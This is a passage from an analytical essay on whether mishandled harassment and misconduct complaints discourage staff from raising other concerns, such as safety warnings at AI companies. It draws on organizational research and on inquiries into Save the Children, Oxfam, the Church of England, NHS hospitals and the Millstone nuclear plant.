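The result for general fairness suggests that employees generalize. If they judged a reporting channel only by its own record, the fairness of the rest of the company should make little difference to whether they use it. The result for follow-through fits the separate-problems view just as well, because a company's failure to follow its ethics policies is direct evidence about its reporting channel.

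Still, Treviño and Weaver measured perceptions of the whole company, and how a company handles harassment is only a small part of what makes it seem fair. Good leaders could produce both fairness and candour, as the common-cause view holds. Someone in a cheerful mood may both rate fairness highly and promise to report problems.

People are also bad at predicting what they would do. Cortina and Berdahl describe an experiment by Woodzicka and LaFrance in which a male interviewer asked 50 women applying for a job mildly harassing questions, such as whether they had a boyfriend. None of them challenged him or refused to answer. Studies that ask people to imagine harassment greatly overestimate how many would confront it, and Cortina and Berdahl left such studies out of their review of how people cope. A survey that asks AI researchers whether they would object to a dangerous launch would probably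 also overestimate how many would do so. Asking whether they had a concern in the past year, and what they did about it, should work better.

It is tempting to join these findings into a chain. A mishandled complaint makes an organization seem unjust, and people in organizations that seem unjust are less willing to report problems, so a mishandled complaint should reduce reports of other problems. The reasoning is sensible, but correlations don't combine so neatly. Suppose that mishandling correlates at 0.3 with perceived injustice, and that perceived injustice correlates at 0.3 with silence. If perceived injustice is the only connection between mishandling and silence, those two correlate at

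0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09,

which is less than 1 percent of the variation. If there are other connections, the correlation between mishandling and silence could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. Only a study that measures both in the same people can narrow this down.

### Voice and psychological safety

Management researchers use *employee voice* to mean speaking up at work with ideas or problems. Several of their findings suggest that treatment in one area affects candour in another. SIOP cites a 2015 study by Frazier and Bowler that linked supervisors' hostility to a worse climate for speaking up and to less speaking up afterwards. It also cites research from 2020 in which people spoke up less when they thought their organization was highly political. A supervisor's hostility may have nothing to do with the subject the employee later avoids, so the 2015 study is fairly good evidence that hostility over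 one subject can silence employees on others within a team. But it gives little reason to expect that a complaint in the sales department would silence a safety team, because the employees it describes have to speak to the same supervisor who was hostile.

*The Social Aftershocks of Voice* reports three studies, including a preregistered experiment, in which suggesting improvements made people proud and pointing out problems made them anxious. Harassment complaints and safety concerns both point out problems, so both may make the people who raise them anxious. A company could therefore receive many suggestions for better safety tests but very few warnings that a test had failed.

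*Psychological safety* is the belief that one can take risks with other people, for example by admitting a mistake, without being punished or humiliated. Amy Edmondson made the idea prominent with a 1999 study of 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Members of teams with more psychological safety were more willing to ask for help, discuss errors and seek criticism. Psychological safety seems a plausible way for the handling of one type of complaint to affect whether people raise another, since it isn't specific to one subject. But Edmondson studied it as a property of teams, and it varied between teams in the same company, which is consistent with the objection that a trusted line manager may matter more than a complaint mishandled elsewhere. A low score could also result from a harassment case, layoffs or a sarcastic team leader, and the score alone doesn't show which.

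Among recent studies, the 2026 survey of British radiographers comes closest to examining cross-type spillover, because it covered both bullying and speaking up for patients among the same workers. It did not cover how their employer had handled complaints.

The US National Academies concluded that sexual harassment, taken as a whole, seriously harms the integrity of research and costs science talented people, according to *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2019), a presentation of their report. They recommended that universities treat harassment as seriously as research misconduct for its effect on research integrity. If harassment damages research at universities, it could plausibly damage safety research at a company too. That damage would not have to involve silence, however, because harassment could cause it simply by driving talented people out.

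None of these studies asked the same workers both how their employer had handled a harassment complaint and whether they had since kept a safety concern to themselves. A study of AI companies would need to ask both questions more than once. A statistical comparison of companies would need many of them, and only a handful build the most capable models. Researchers would probably have to compare teams within a company before and after a complaint became known, and they would need the company to give them access.

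### Why few complaints can mean two different things

Companies and critics often use the number of complaints as evidence about a workplace. The number depends on two things:

complaints = incidents × share of incidents that people report.

A board that sees only the number of harassment complaints cannot tell a fairly healthy workplace from one where people are afraid to report. If a company has 10 incidents in a year and people report 60 percent of them, it receives 6 complaints. A company with 60 incidents also receives 6 if people report only 10 percent.

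Trends in complaint numbers are just as misleading. Suppose a company has 40 incidents of harassment a year and people report 20 percent of them, which makes 8 complaints. After the company improves its procedure, incidents fall to 30 and people report 40 percent of them, so complaints rise to 12. Harassment has fallen by a quarter, but an executive who had promised fewer complaints would seem to have failed because complaints rose by half.

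Edmondson found a similar problem in an earlier study of drug errors in eight hospital units, published in 1996. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, which she attributed to nurses there being more willing to report errors. Eight units are too few to prove much, but the result shows how error records can make a good unit appear more dangerous.

Stubben and Welch (2020) examined the same problem on a much larger scale, with records from a major supplier of internal reporting systems to companies. Companies whose staff made more internal reports went on to have fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. This suggests that a high number of reports often means that staff trust the system and that managers fix problems early. But companies that encourage reports may be better run in other ways, which could explain the lower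 fines. A rise in reports can also be a bad sign, since a company where harassment has doubled will probably receive more complaints.

An employer that surveys all its staff, instead of waiting for complaints, can learn about some of the misconduct that people never formally report. U.S. Courts (2025) surveyed the staff of the federal judiciary, and about 14,000 responded. Of these, 922 (6.6 percent) said they had experienced abusive conduct, and 292 (2.1 percent) said they had experienced retaliation.

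Even a survey may miss some misconduct. Among staff who worked in judges' chambers, 4.6 percent reported wrongful conduct of some kind, compared with 8.1 percent in clerks' offices and 8.9 percent in probation and pretrial services. Judges may treat their own staff better, but chambers are small and a young lawyer's career can depend on one judge's recommendation, so some staff may have kept quiet. Staff at a nonprofit with ten employees would have still more reason to do so.

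Safety concerns are even harder to count. People who have experienced harassment usually know that something happened, even if they don't call it harassment, but everyone may miss a dangerous flaw in a model. Staff also settle most concerns in conversation, as OpenAI encourages them to. If a company's hotline received four safety reports in a year, its models could be safe, managers could be solving problems before anyone needed the hotline, or researchers could be afraid to use it. Asking staff how many concerns they had kept to themselves would at least help show whether they were afraid.

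The table sets out how far the evidence supports each kind of spillover.

| Kind of spillover | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Same-type, on the person who complained | Retaliation is common, and people who experience betrayal are likelier to want to leave (Smidt and colleagues) | Good evidence of harm, but little about whether the person would complain again |
| Same-type, on colleagues | Students who had heard of bad experiences reported less (Dufour) | Moderate, and mostly from universities |
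| Cross-type, from general unfairness to reports of other problems | Employees who see their company as fair are more willing to report ethical problems (Treviño and Weaver) | Moderate for a correlation, weak for a cause |
| Cross-type, from the handling of misconduct complaints to safety concerns | Hostile supervisors hear less (SIOP), and radiographers who experience more bullying describe a worse climate for speaking up about patients | Indirect, because these studies measured mistreatment and not the handling of complaints |

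## What safeguarding reviews of charities and a church found

Charity workers and clergy, like many people in AI safety, often believe that much depends on their organization's reputation, and that can seem like a reason to keep misconduct quiet.

A *safeguarding review* is an inquiry into how an organization protected people from abuse and dealt with reports of it. Reviewers can often read internal emails and question the people who made the decisions, which survey researchers can rarely do. Reviews of two British charities and the Church of England describe in detail how leaders handled complaints, but contain less about whether people kept making them.

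### Save the Children UK

In January 2012 a woman told the human resources department of Save the Children UK that the chief executive had behaved inappropriately towards her. The fullest account of what followed is the Charity Commission's *Statement of the Results of an Inquiry*, published in March 2020. The Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, examined more than 15,000 documents but did not try to decide whether the allegations were true. The chief executive accepted some of the 2012 allegations and disputed others.

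Human resources told the woman that she could complain informally or formally, and that a formal complaint would lead to an investigation. She wanted the behaviour to stop and chose the informal route. The chair of trustees spoke to the chief executive, who wrote her a letter of apology and, by his own account, lost that year's bonus. Someone also drafted a warning letter, which the chief executive says he never received. Most of the trustees did not hear about the complaint.

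Three years later two more women complained about him. One came forward after a focus group on the results of a staff survey, and described events going back to 2013. Neither wanted to make a formal complaint, because they hoped to keep a good working relationship with him. They met him together with human resources and the vice-chair, and he apologized. The full board again heard nothing for months.

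The trustees then hired a law firm, Lewis Silkin, to examine how the charity had dealt with all three complaints. It found that human resources staff had misunderstood the charity's policy in 2012. They believed that an informal complaint ruled out disciplinary action, but the policy allowed the charity to investigate even if the complainant chose the informal route. Lewis Silkin found no evidence that any trustee had pressed the women to keep their complaints informal, and thought a proper process might have reached the same result.

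The woman who had complained in 2012 prompted that review. She recalled being told then that any repetition would bring stronger action, and she was upset to learn that the charity had settled the 2015 complaints with another apology. She was scared to raise her concerns formally again, but she raised them in August 2015 and filed a formal grievance in September. This time the charity responded well. Trustees met at once, and the chair assured her that her career would not suffer.

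That same month the charity received allegations of inappropriate behaviour by its director of policy and quickly convened a disciplinary panel. He resigned before the hearing. He told the Commission that he was dissatisfied with the investigation and that "exaggerated versions" of the complaints had reached colleagues and the press.

The chief executive resigned in October 2015, and the trustees decided not to reopen the complaints against him. His next employer said it had not known about the complaints when it recruited him. The Commission accepted that Save the Children could not have disclosed them in a reference, because it had handled them informally and had not begun disciplinary proceedings.

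When the charity told the Commission about the woman's grievance, it said the case involved a "different senior staff member" and left out that he was the chief executive. The Commission judged both this omission and the failure to inform the whole board in March 2015 to be mismanagement. Watkins (2020), in *Reflections from the CEO on the Charity Commission report findings*, accepted the findings in full on the charity's behalf. In 2018, the former chair of trustees had denied a cover-up, according to Devex's *Save the Children UK mismanaged sexual misconduct complaints*.

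Lewis Silkin's second report, on the charity's culture, drew on 405 survey responses. Some staff did not feel able to report concerns, because they feared a reprimand or other disadvantage. Some people who had reported something never learned the outcome. The new chair worried about leaks and gave the written report to only some of the trustees.

The charity later introduced mandatory training and a confidential "integrity hotline", according to Save the Children UK's *BBC publishes extracts from a 2015 confidential report*. In 2018 it asked Suzanne Shale, an expert in organizational ethics, to review its culture again. She found progress since 2015, but some staff who experienced harassment or bullying still did not report it. The charity also still had to build trust in its investigations, especially those into senior people.

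Save the Children received 18 complaints of harassment or bullying between 2016 and the middle of 2018, far fewer than the staff responses to Shale's review would suggest. Civil Society's *Save the Children review reveals extent of sexual harassment of staff* (2018) reports that 28 percent of staff said they had experienced discrimination or harassment in the past three years, while BBC News' *Save the Children review details harassment of staff* gives the figure as almost one in five. Even the lower figure would mean roughly 200 people in a staff of about 1,100, if those who answered were typical. The complaints did not include discrimination, and some incidents may have been minor, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

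The Commission checked a sample of the complaint files from those years and found no sign of systemic mishandling. If the sample was representative, the charity had handled complaints fairly competently for two years, but many of its staff still did not trust it to do so.

### Oxfam GB

Oxfam GB was among the first charities to respond to the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti. In July 2011, a senior employee passed on allegations that some of its foreign staff there regularly used prostitutes in Oxfam accommodation. Oxfam GB's *Written Evidence to International Development Select Committee*, submitted to British MPs in 2018, describes how the charity handled the allegations.

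Oxfam began more formally than Save the Children had. It sent investigators, who interviewed 40 witnesses, and it dismissed four people. But it agreed to give the most senior man, the country director, a "phased and dignified exit" if he cooperated with the rest of the investigation. According to Oxfam, he had admitted using prostitutes at his Oxfam residence and offered to resign. Oxfam's leaders wanted to avoid disrupting the aid programme and damaging the charity's reputation, according to the regulator's findings as reported in Devex's *Oxfam safeguarding failings laid bare*.

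Witnesses had reason to be afraid. Three of the men under investigation threatened a witness, according to DW's *Staff bullied witness* (2018). Information that could have identified a witness also leaked, according to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019).

In August 2011 Oxfam told the Charity Commission that it had dismissed staff for misconduct that included inappropriate sexual behaviour, and that nobody had alleged any abuse of beneficiaries. Four days later the Commission replied that it had "no regulatory concerns". The British government's aid department, a donor, received a letter that mentioned bullying and abuse of power but not sexual behaviour.

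The case reopened in February 2018, after *The Times* obtained Oxfam's internal report. In June 2019 the Charity Commission concluded that Oxfam had not adequately checked whether any of the victims were children and had not reported allegations of child abuse by its staff. The Commission found no evidence of a cover-up, but it found that Oxfam's reports to the Commission and to donors had been less than "full and frank", partly because the charity wanted to protect its reputation and its relationships with donors.

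Oxfam accepted the findings. Its former leaders said through a lawyer that in 2011 they had investigated immediately, suspended the suspects and publicly announced the dismissals. They acknowledged that their efforts, then and later, had not been enough.

Those efforts had included many new policies. Oxfam opened a whistleblowing hotline in five languages in September 2011 and later trained 71 employees around the world to receive reports. As late as December 2017, the Charity Commission commended several examples of best practice at Oxfam. But the team that handled the reports was too small. Its members warned Oxfam's leaders, who repeatedly failed between 2015 and 2017 to provide the extra resources they had promised.

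The Commission also criticized Oxfam for doing too little to find out why people in the countries where it worked were reluctant to report misconduct. Oxfam then published studies of this reluctance in Iraq, Myanmar and Ghana. By September 2020 it had fully completed 69 of the 100 improvements it had committed to, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity inquiry follow-up* (2021).

Complaints about senior people remained hard to settle. Oxfam's chief executive, Halima Begum, left in December 2025 amid allegations of bullying, after the board said it had lost faith in her leadership. Other charity leaders defended her, and a trustee named Singh resigned over the board's treatment of her, as Civil Society's *Oxfam trustee resigns from board over ‘inhumane’ treatment of ex-CEO* reports. An employment lawyer whom Oxfam commissioned found that the trustees had acted in good faith and within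 their powers. The board cited legal proceedings as a reason not to disclose more, according to Civil Society's *Trustees acted ‘in good faith’ over CEO’s departure, Oxfam-commissioned review finds* (2026). Begum's defenders thought Oxfam had been unfair to a senior woman, whereas critics in 2018, when the Haiti case became public, thought it had been too gentle with a senior man. The public did not have enough information to judge either case at the time the person left.

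### The Church of England

John Smyth, a barrister and lay minister, chaired the trust behind Christian holiday camps for boys from English private schools. Keith Makin's independent review, which the Church published in November 2024, found that Smyth abused at least 115 children and young men in three countries over five decades. Church Times' *‘Prolific, brutal and horrific’* (2024) describes the findings in detail.

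In February 1982 a young man tried to kill himself because he was afraid of Smyth's beatings. The trust investigated, and a priest wrote a confidential report that identified crimes. The recipients, who included six clergymen, did not go to the police, and some clergy warned people about Smyth privately instead. Makin concluded that the recipients took part in "an active cover-up". David Fletcher, the clergyman who ran the camps, told Makin he had thought publicity would "do the work of God immense damage". Smyth moved to Zimbabwe and later to South Africa, and went on abusing boys.

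Senior Church leaders, including Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, knew about Smyth's abuse from July 2013. A safeguarding adviser contacted the police and says they told her they could take the case no further. Church leaders assumed this contact counted as a report, although the police made no crime record. A bishop wrote to a colleague in South Africa, but nobody followed up effectively. The police investigated Smyth only after Channel 4 News broadcast the story in 2017, and he died in 2018 before they finished.

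Welby apologized for having "personally failed" to make sure that anyone investigated energetically, and later resigned. He maintains that he knew nothing of the abuse before 2013, but Makin thought he had probably heard some concerns about Smyth in the 1980s. Welby has also contested some of the findings about the later period, arguing that the police had received the allegations and had told the Church not to investigate further, in case it harmed their own enquiries (Christian Today, *Church of England releases final report on Makin Review*). If he is right, the inaction after 2013 owed more to deference to the police than to protecting the Church, though that would not excuse the silence of 1982.

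Makin had to judge people by the standards of their own time. This mattered because some people had explained the beatings as over-enthusiastic corporal punishment, which was still common in English schools in 1982. According to Law and Religion UK's *Makin review of the Smyth case published*, he rejected this explanation because Smyth's acts were crimes.

Makin attributed the failures largely to deference towards powerful men and the wish to protect reputations. A lack of rules explains less of the failure, because the Church had formal safeguarding policies from 1995 and officials who knew about Smyth still did not act on them. Makin recommended a wholly independent body to oversee safeguarding. The Church had already tried a similar body, the Independent Safeguarding Board, but ended its members' contracts in 2023 after relations broke down. By June 2026 the Church had accepted 24 of Makin's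 27 recommendations in full and the other three in part, and had made its safeguarding codes mandatory. It had not finished setting up the independent body, according to Law and Religion UK's *Recommendations on Makin Review*.

A group of survivors told Church Times they had "little confidence" the Church would act, because dozens of earlier reviews had made similar recommendations. They still thought the new review might lead other victims to come forward.

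### How a mission becomes a reason not to act

The three organizations made similar mistakes, though not all of the same ones.

| Step | Save the Children UK | Oxfam GB | Church of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal handling | Two apologies and no investigation | Little in 2011, but leaders had missed earlier warnings | A confidential report and private warnings |
| Departure before a full inquiry | Both executives resigned | The country director negotiated his exit | Smyth left for Africa |
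| Narrow disclosure | Left out that the complaint concerned the chief executive | Denied any allegations of abuse of beneficiaries | Did not tell the police in 1982 |
| Reputation before inquiry | Defensive public statements in 2018 | Worry about donors | Fear of harming "the work of God" |
| New policies, old practice | Staff still did not report | Too few people to handle reports | Officials ignored the policies of 1995 |

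All three women at Save the Children asked for informal handling, and for sensible reasons. Its main disadvantage is that it leaves no findings. When the next woman complains, the organization has no earlier findings to compare her complaint with, and a future employer has none to ask about. A resignation can have the same effect. An employer can't stop people from resigning, but it can finish the investigation and record the result. Oxfam's chair said in 2019 that the charity's current policies would no longer let a country director resign without a fuller investigation.

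Fletcher's argument has some force, because scandals do harm good causes. More than 7,000 people cancelled their donations to Oxfam after the Haiti story broke, and the charity had to cut £16 million of aid projects, according to Church Times. People who depended on that aid presumably suffered for misconduct they had no part in.

But those losses followed a newspaper exposé that accused Oxfam of hiding the truth for more than six years. They don't show what Oxfam would have lost by disclosing everything in 2011, which might have been much less. The argument also counts the harm from exposure but not the harm the accused person may go on to do, which in Smyth's case included decades of abuse in Africa.

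Commitment to the mission is a weaker explanation for the failures at Save the Children. Much of what went wrong there in 2012 and early 2015 came from a misread policy and from legal advice that human resources did not fully share with the trustees. Minutes from August 2015 record that the trustees agreed to do right by the individuals first and deal with the charity's reputation second. An organization can evidently mishandle complaints against its leader even if nobody decides that the cause matters more than the victims.

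Leaders who think they are helping to prevent human extinction could make a much stronger version of Fletcher's argument, and people in effective altruism have reported hearing such excuses. On the common-cause view, leaders could also use the same argument to excuse hiding a failed safety test.

### Whether people stopped reporting

The most detailed evidence on how the handling of one misconduct complaint affects a complainant's willingness to make another comes from the woman who complained at Save the Children in 2012, and it is mixed. The charity's handling of her first complaint left her frightened of making another, but she did so anyway because she learned that other women had complained about the same man. She might have stayed silent if the charity had kept the 2015 complaints completely confidential.

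The evidence about colleagues is harder to interpret. Staff at Save the Children were afraid to report in 2015, but few can have known about the 2012 complaint, since even most of the trustees did not. Lewis Silkin also heard about low trust in senior leaders, heavy demands with little support, and managers who sometimes swore at staff, any of which could have discouraged people from reporting. The Charity Commission concluded that the allegations and the charity's response had "a corrosive impact on the internal culture", but it did not separate the effect of the response from that of the alleged behaviour.

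Many of Smyth's victims told nobody for more than 40 years. Fear and shame keep many victims of abuse silent whatever an institution does, so their silence is not good evidence of spillover either.

As far as is known, none of the three inquiries found that staff had withheld a different kind of warning because of how a misconduct complaint had ended. The Save the Children inquiry was unlikely to find this, because it did not examine the charity's work with children. In its general advice to charities, the Commission warns that tolerating even low-level poor behaviour can make people unwilling to raise concerns, and that more serious harm can follow, including in a charity's work. This is very close to saying that the handling of misconduct complaints affects whether people raise other kinds of concerns, but the Commission gives no example.

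Oxfam's history fits that claim poorly. The first allegations from staff in Haiti included fraud and negligence as well as sexual misconduct. In later years the safeguarding team repeatedly told leaders that it lacked resources, but they did too little about it. Similarly, Save the Children reviewed its old files in 2018 and sent the regulator 21 reports of incidents that it had been told about and should have reported earlier.

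Whistleblowers at Oxfam eventually approached the Commission, and someone gave the internal report to *The Times*. This fits the idea that staff who lose faith in their leaders may turn to outsiders, though the whistleblowers may have acted for reasons unrelated to how Oxfam had treated earlier complainants.

### The organizations that nobody reviewed

Regulators and churches rarely commission inquiries like these without a scandal. The Commission calls it "very unusual" to investigate staff conduct inside a charity, and it did so at Save the Children only after weeks of critical press coverage. The Church of England expects to hold formal independent reviews in only a minority of cases. The published reviews therefore leave out nearly all the organizations that handled complaints well, and those whose mishandling was never discovered.

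It is hard to tell which mistakes matter when reviews cover only organizations that handled complaints badly. Suppose that 16 of 20 reviewed organizations had first tried to settle a complaint informally. Informal handling would look dangerous, even if 80 percent of the organizations that handled their complaints well had also started that way. In that case, starting informally would make no difference to the outcome, and banning it would only take away an option that many complainants want.

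These reviews took place because people eventually talked, including the woman at Save the Children, the whistleblowers at Oxfam and some of Smyth's victims. An organization that had silenced all its staff would probably never be reviewed. The reviews are therefore especially likely to miss the places where mishandled complaints silenced people most, and the lack of cross-type spillover in them is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

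A researcher also cannot assume that an organization without a scandal handled its complaints well. In 2011, the Commission closed the Haiti case within days, based on what Oxfam had chosen to tell it. If nobody had leaked the internal report, Oxfam might still appear to have investigated a serious complaint promptly and dismissed the people responsible.

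## What reviews of hospitals, nuclear plants and a bank regulator found

Nurses, reactor engineers and bank examiners have to warn of danger as part of their jobs, and hospitals and nuclear regulators count many of the warnings. If mishandled misconduct complaints make people hold back such warnings, investigators should be more likely to notice it in these workplaces than in a charity or a church. But most inquiries into these workplaces followed a scandal, so they too leave out the places that handled complaints well.

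### Bullying and patient safety in English hospitals

In 2014 the British government asked Robert Francis, a barrister, to examine how the National Health Service (NHS) in England treated staff who raised concerns. He had already led a public inquiry into failings at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. More than 600 people wrote to his Freedom to Speak Up Review (2015), mostly about bad experiences, and they mentioned bullying more often than any other problem.

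Some of the staff in Francis's review had complained about a bully or were afraid to. Others had raised a concern about patients and said the bullying began afterwards. Francis's full report, reprinted by the health professions regulator HCPC (2015), describes one such case. A healthcare professional told his hospital trust that staff were not following procedures. When the trust circulated a report on the problem, colleagues worked out who had prompted it, and some of them bullied him. He reported the bullying, but nobody acted. Because he had raised his safety concern before the bullying began, his case can't show that a mishandled misconduct complaint discouraged someone from raising a safety concern.

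Francis believed that bullying endangers patients because workers who suffer or see it are "much less likely to raise the safety concerns" that leaders need to know about. For example, a junior staff member who notices a surgeon about to make a mistake may not speak up in time if the surgeon is known as a bully. This is plausible, but Francis did not measure it. He quoted the doctors' regulator, the General Medical Council, making the same claim about trainees. The council had surveyed about 50,000 trainees, and 8 percent said they had experienced bullying. Francis did not compare how often those trainees and the others reported dangers to patients.

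The trainees mostly blamed senior doctors they worked with, and relatively few blamed managers. This fits the idea that bullies mainly silence people on their own teams.

Inspectors found a culture of bullying at one trust, which sought help from Acas, a public body that helps settle workplace disputes. Employees said they were frightened to speak up, and some feared that clinical mistakes were going unreported as a result. These employees themselves linked misconduct to patient safety, but they were describing the effect of bullying, not of how the trust handled complaints about it.

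Two of Francis's cases involve the handling of complaints. In one, a consultant bullied a junior doctor. The doctor's predecessors had complained about the same treatment and, as far as they knew, management had done nothing. He still complained many times to the medical director and several training bodies. The trust eventually invited him to a meeting with the consultant and human resources, where he heard that the consultant would end his career if he talked to outsiders. He later moved to another job with little confidence left in the trust's managers. It is not known whether he ever kept quiet about a danger to patients.

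The other case went better. Board members at a trust received anonymous letters alleging favouritism and offensive behaviour among midwives. An outside review found no evidence of favouritism but recommended changes, and the trust shared the findings with staff, who thought the process was fair. Patient complaints then fell, and no more anonymous letters arrived. Handling the misconduct claim well may have helped patients, but the changes to the service could have done so even if no one became more willing to speak up.

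Francis also heard from employers who thought some staff raised safety concerns to delay disciplinary action. One contributor said that every potential whistleblowing case they had helped to investigate was a cynical distraction. Francis accepted that this sometimes happened, but he thought employers too often used the suspicion as an excuse to ignore concerns that might be valid whatever the motive. Other contributors said that employers reported whistleblowers to their professional regulators in retaliation. HCPC replied that it has to investigate any accusation that meets its threshold, "regardless of the motives behind it". A regulator has little choice if patients may be at risk, but the policy lets an employer get a critic investigated by making a serious enough accusation.

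### What hospital staff said in surveys

Nearly 20,000 people answered Francis's survey, including 15,120 who worked in NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals and other services. Respondents volunteered, so they may not have been typical. About a third of the trust staff had raised a concern about suspected wrongdoing. Among those who had not, 17.9 percent cited a lack of trust in the system and 14.9 percent cited fear of victimization. These percentages understate how common silence was among people with something to report, because many who had raised no concern had none to raise.

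The survey also defined "wrongdoing" too broadly to separate the two kinds of spillover. About 43 percent of the trust staff who had raised a concern had raised one about harassment or bullying. When respondents reported how managers treated them afterwards, some were describing the response to a misconduct claim, others the response to a warning about patients, and others perhaps both.

Their treatment was often poor. Of those who had raised a concern, 17.3 percent said managers had victimized them and 8.8 percent said managers had praised them. Colleagues were kinder, with 8.2 percent reporting victimization by co-workers and 15.6 percent reporting praise. Just over 60 percent were not satisfied with the response to their concern, yet 72 percent said they would probably raise one again if they suspected serious wrongdoing. Those two groups must overlap. At least

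60.5 + 72.0 − 100 = 32.5 percent

were dissatisfied and still willing. People tend to overestimate their own courage, but these respondents had already spoken up at least once. A bad response evidently doesn't silence everyone who receives it.

The differences between ethnic groups come closest to suggesting cross-type spillover.

| Trust staff who had raised a concern | Ethnic minority staff | White staff |
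|---|---|---|
| Had raised one about harassment or bullying | 49.3% | 42.4% |
| Had raised one about discrimination | 32.4% | 12.8% |
| Were satisfied with the response | 27.0% | 40.7% |
| Would probably report serious wrongdoing again | 59.0% | 73.4% |

Ethnic minority staff had complained about misconduct more often than white staff, were less satisfied with the response, and were less willing to report serious wrongdoing of any kind. If their experience with those complaints made them less willing to report, that would be cross-type spillover. But even among people who had never raised a concern, 24.1 percent of ethnic minority staff gave fear of victimization as a reason for not doing so, compared with 13.8 percent of white staff. Some of the difference in willingness may therefore have existed before anyone complained.

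The much larger annual NHS Staff Survey suggests that little has changed since. In 2013, 72 percent of respondents were confident that it was safe to raise a concern. In the 2025 survey, 71.1 percent felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026), though the questions may not be identical. Only 55.5 percent were confident that their organization would address such a concern, so NHS staff seem to worry at least as much that speaking up will achieve nothing as that it will put them at risk.

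Picker's *2025 NHS Staff Survey* (2026) gives a headline figure of 25 percent for harassment, bullying and abuse. Much of the abuse hospital staff face comes from patients and visitors, so this figure doesn't measure how colleagues or managers behave. Discrimination from managers or colleagues affected 8.77 percent of staff, which NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026) describes as the lowest share ever after a long decline. Confidence in raising clinical concerns has stayed about the same for five years.

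NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025*, which covers the latest survey, also notes that staff became more likely to report bullying, harassment and violence while some indicators on raising concerns worsened. If willingness to report misconduct strongly affected willingness to report danger, the two would probably have moved together. However, one year of national averages is weak evidence, because an improvement at some hospitals could hide a decline at others.

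Comparing hospitals would be more informative. Patient Safety Learning reports that 30.2 percent of staff in community trusts could not say they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, compared with 45.5 percent in ambulance trusts. NHS Providers' *On the Day Briefing* describes an index that the National Guardian's Office built from four of the survey's questions to compare how freely staff speak up in each trust. A researcher could compare this index with each trust's record on harassment complaints. One person told Francis's researchers that, in their opinion, people who raise concerns come to harm in the same trusts that have a bullying culture. Even a strong correlation would leave open whether bad leaders caused both problems.

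Francis found that bullying and silence about patients occurred together, and argued that bullying caused some of the silence. Neither he nor the staff survey isolated the effect of mishandling a complaint.

### How the US nuclear regulator treats silence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear reactors and expects their operators to maintain a *safety conscious work environment*. In such a workplace, employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation, and managers review the concerns promptly, rank them by importance to safety, and tell employees the outcome.

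In a policy statement, NRC (1996) warned that if workers believe a colleague suffered retaliation for raising a concern, the chilling effect endangers nuclear safety.

The NRC's inspection manual defines a *chilled work environment* as one where employees perceive that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. Atomic Insights' *Congressman Upton to Chairman Jaczko* quotes the definition, which lists "an event, interaction, decision or policy change" as possible causes. A badly handled harassment complaint could be such an event, although the NRC's policy statement is about people who suffer for raising concerns.

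When the NRC suspects a chilled environment, it can send the operator a *chilling effect letter*. In a letter to the research reactor MURR, the NRC said it was concerned that a violation of the rules protecting employees "may occur" and that actions against individuals might discourage others. It asked what MURR was doing to make sure employees felt free to raise concerns. The NRC can therefore ask about the effect on colleagues before anyone has established that the operator retaliated.

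### Millstone

The NRC's best-documented failure of this kind happened at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut owned by Northeast Utilities. Unit 1's licence required operators to leave used fuel in the reactor for at least 150 hours after a shutdown so that it could cool. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), they often started moving it earlier. They also routinely moved the entire core into a storage pool, although the plant's safety studies assumed they would move only part of it and the pool's cooling system was not designed for that much heat.

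A redacted NRC document describes how one worker pursued concerns about spent fuel. The worker wrote to a senior manager that the company's responses were unsatisfactory and that the next step might involve the NRC. A company task force did not resolve the matter to the worker's satisfaction, so he or she went to Northeast's internal programme for safety concerns and to the NRC.

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) reports that Northeast's own studies had repeatedly found since 1991 that managers lacked accountability, did not fix problems adequately, and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. Another internal study in January 1996 found that the programme for handling these concerns was still ineffective, that executives had never supported it enough, and that managers were generally unable to admit mistakes.

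All three Millstone reactors were out of operation by early 1996. In June the NRC required the plant to get the commissioners' permission to restart. An NRC team then reported on ten years of employee concerns. The NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, which the team took as a sign that the company was not resolving concerns itself. Employees also believed that the company had not properly disciplined managers responsible for punishing people who raised concerns.

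On October 24 the NRC ordered Northeast to produce a plan for dealing with employees' concerns and protecting the people who raised them. Northeast also had to hire an independent organization to oversee the plan and give it unrestricted access to the site. The overseers had to survey employees, check investigations into harassment and retaliation, and send their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time. If an employee did not want to take a concern to the company or the NRC, the overseers had to pass it to the NRC and protect the employee's identity from others.

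Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose contract barred them from working for the company's plants for a year after the order ended so that the prospect of future work would not bias their findings. Recovery was uneven. In the summer of 1997, Northeast and the consultants had to investigate possible retaliation against employees who worked on motor-operated valves. The consultants also reported that 100 percent of the employees they interviewed would raise a safety concern, but the NRC explained to a critic that this figure included people who might go to the NRC instead of the company.

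The commissioners allowed Unit 3 to restart in June 1998. In January 1999 the NRC's senior manager recommended ending the outside supervision (Travers 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*). Employee surveys were positive, and the number of allegations reaching the NRC had fallen substantially over four or five months.

The NRC had treated many allegations as a sign of trouble at Millstone and later treated fewer as a sign of recovery. Treating fewer allegations as recovery is reasonable only with other evidence, since frightened employees also make few allegations. The NRC had surveys, regular site visits and the consultants' reports to help it distinguish recovery from fear. Thompson (1997), in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations*, proposed better monitoring of allegations as one indicator among several. English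 health inspectors similarly began treating an implausibly low number of reported concerns as a warning sign.

It is harder to establish how many Millstone employees had kept quiet. The NRC inferred from the number of problems being found at the plants that some employees had been reluctant to report them. But employees might also have missed the problems, or reported them to managers who did nothing. The NRC's own team found that managers frequently identified problems but failed to correct them, so defects could have accumulated even if employees had reported them.

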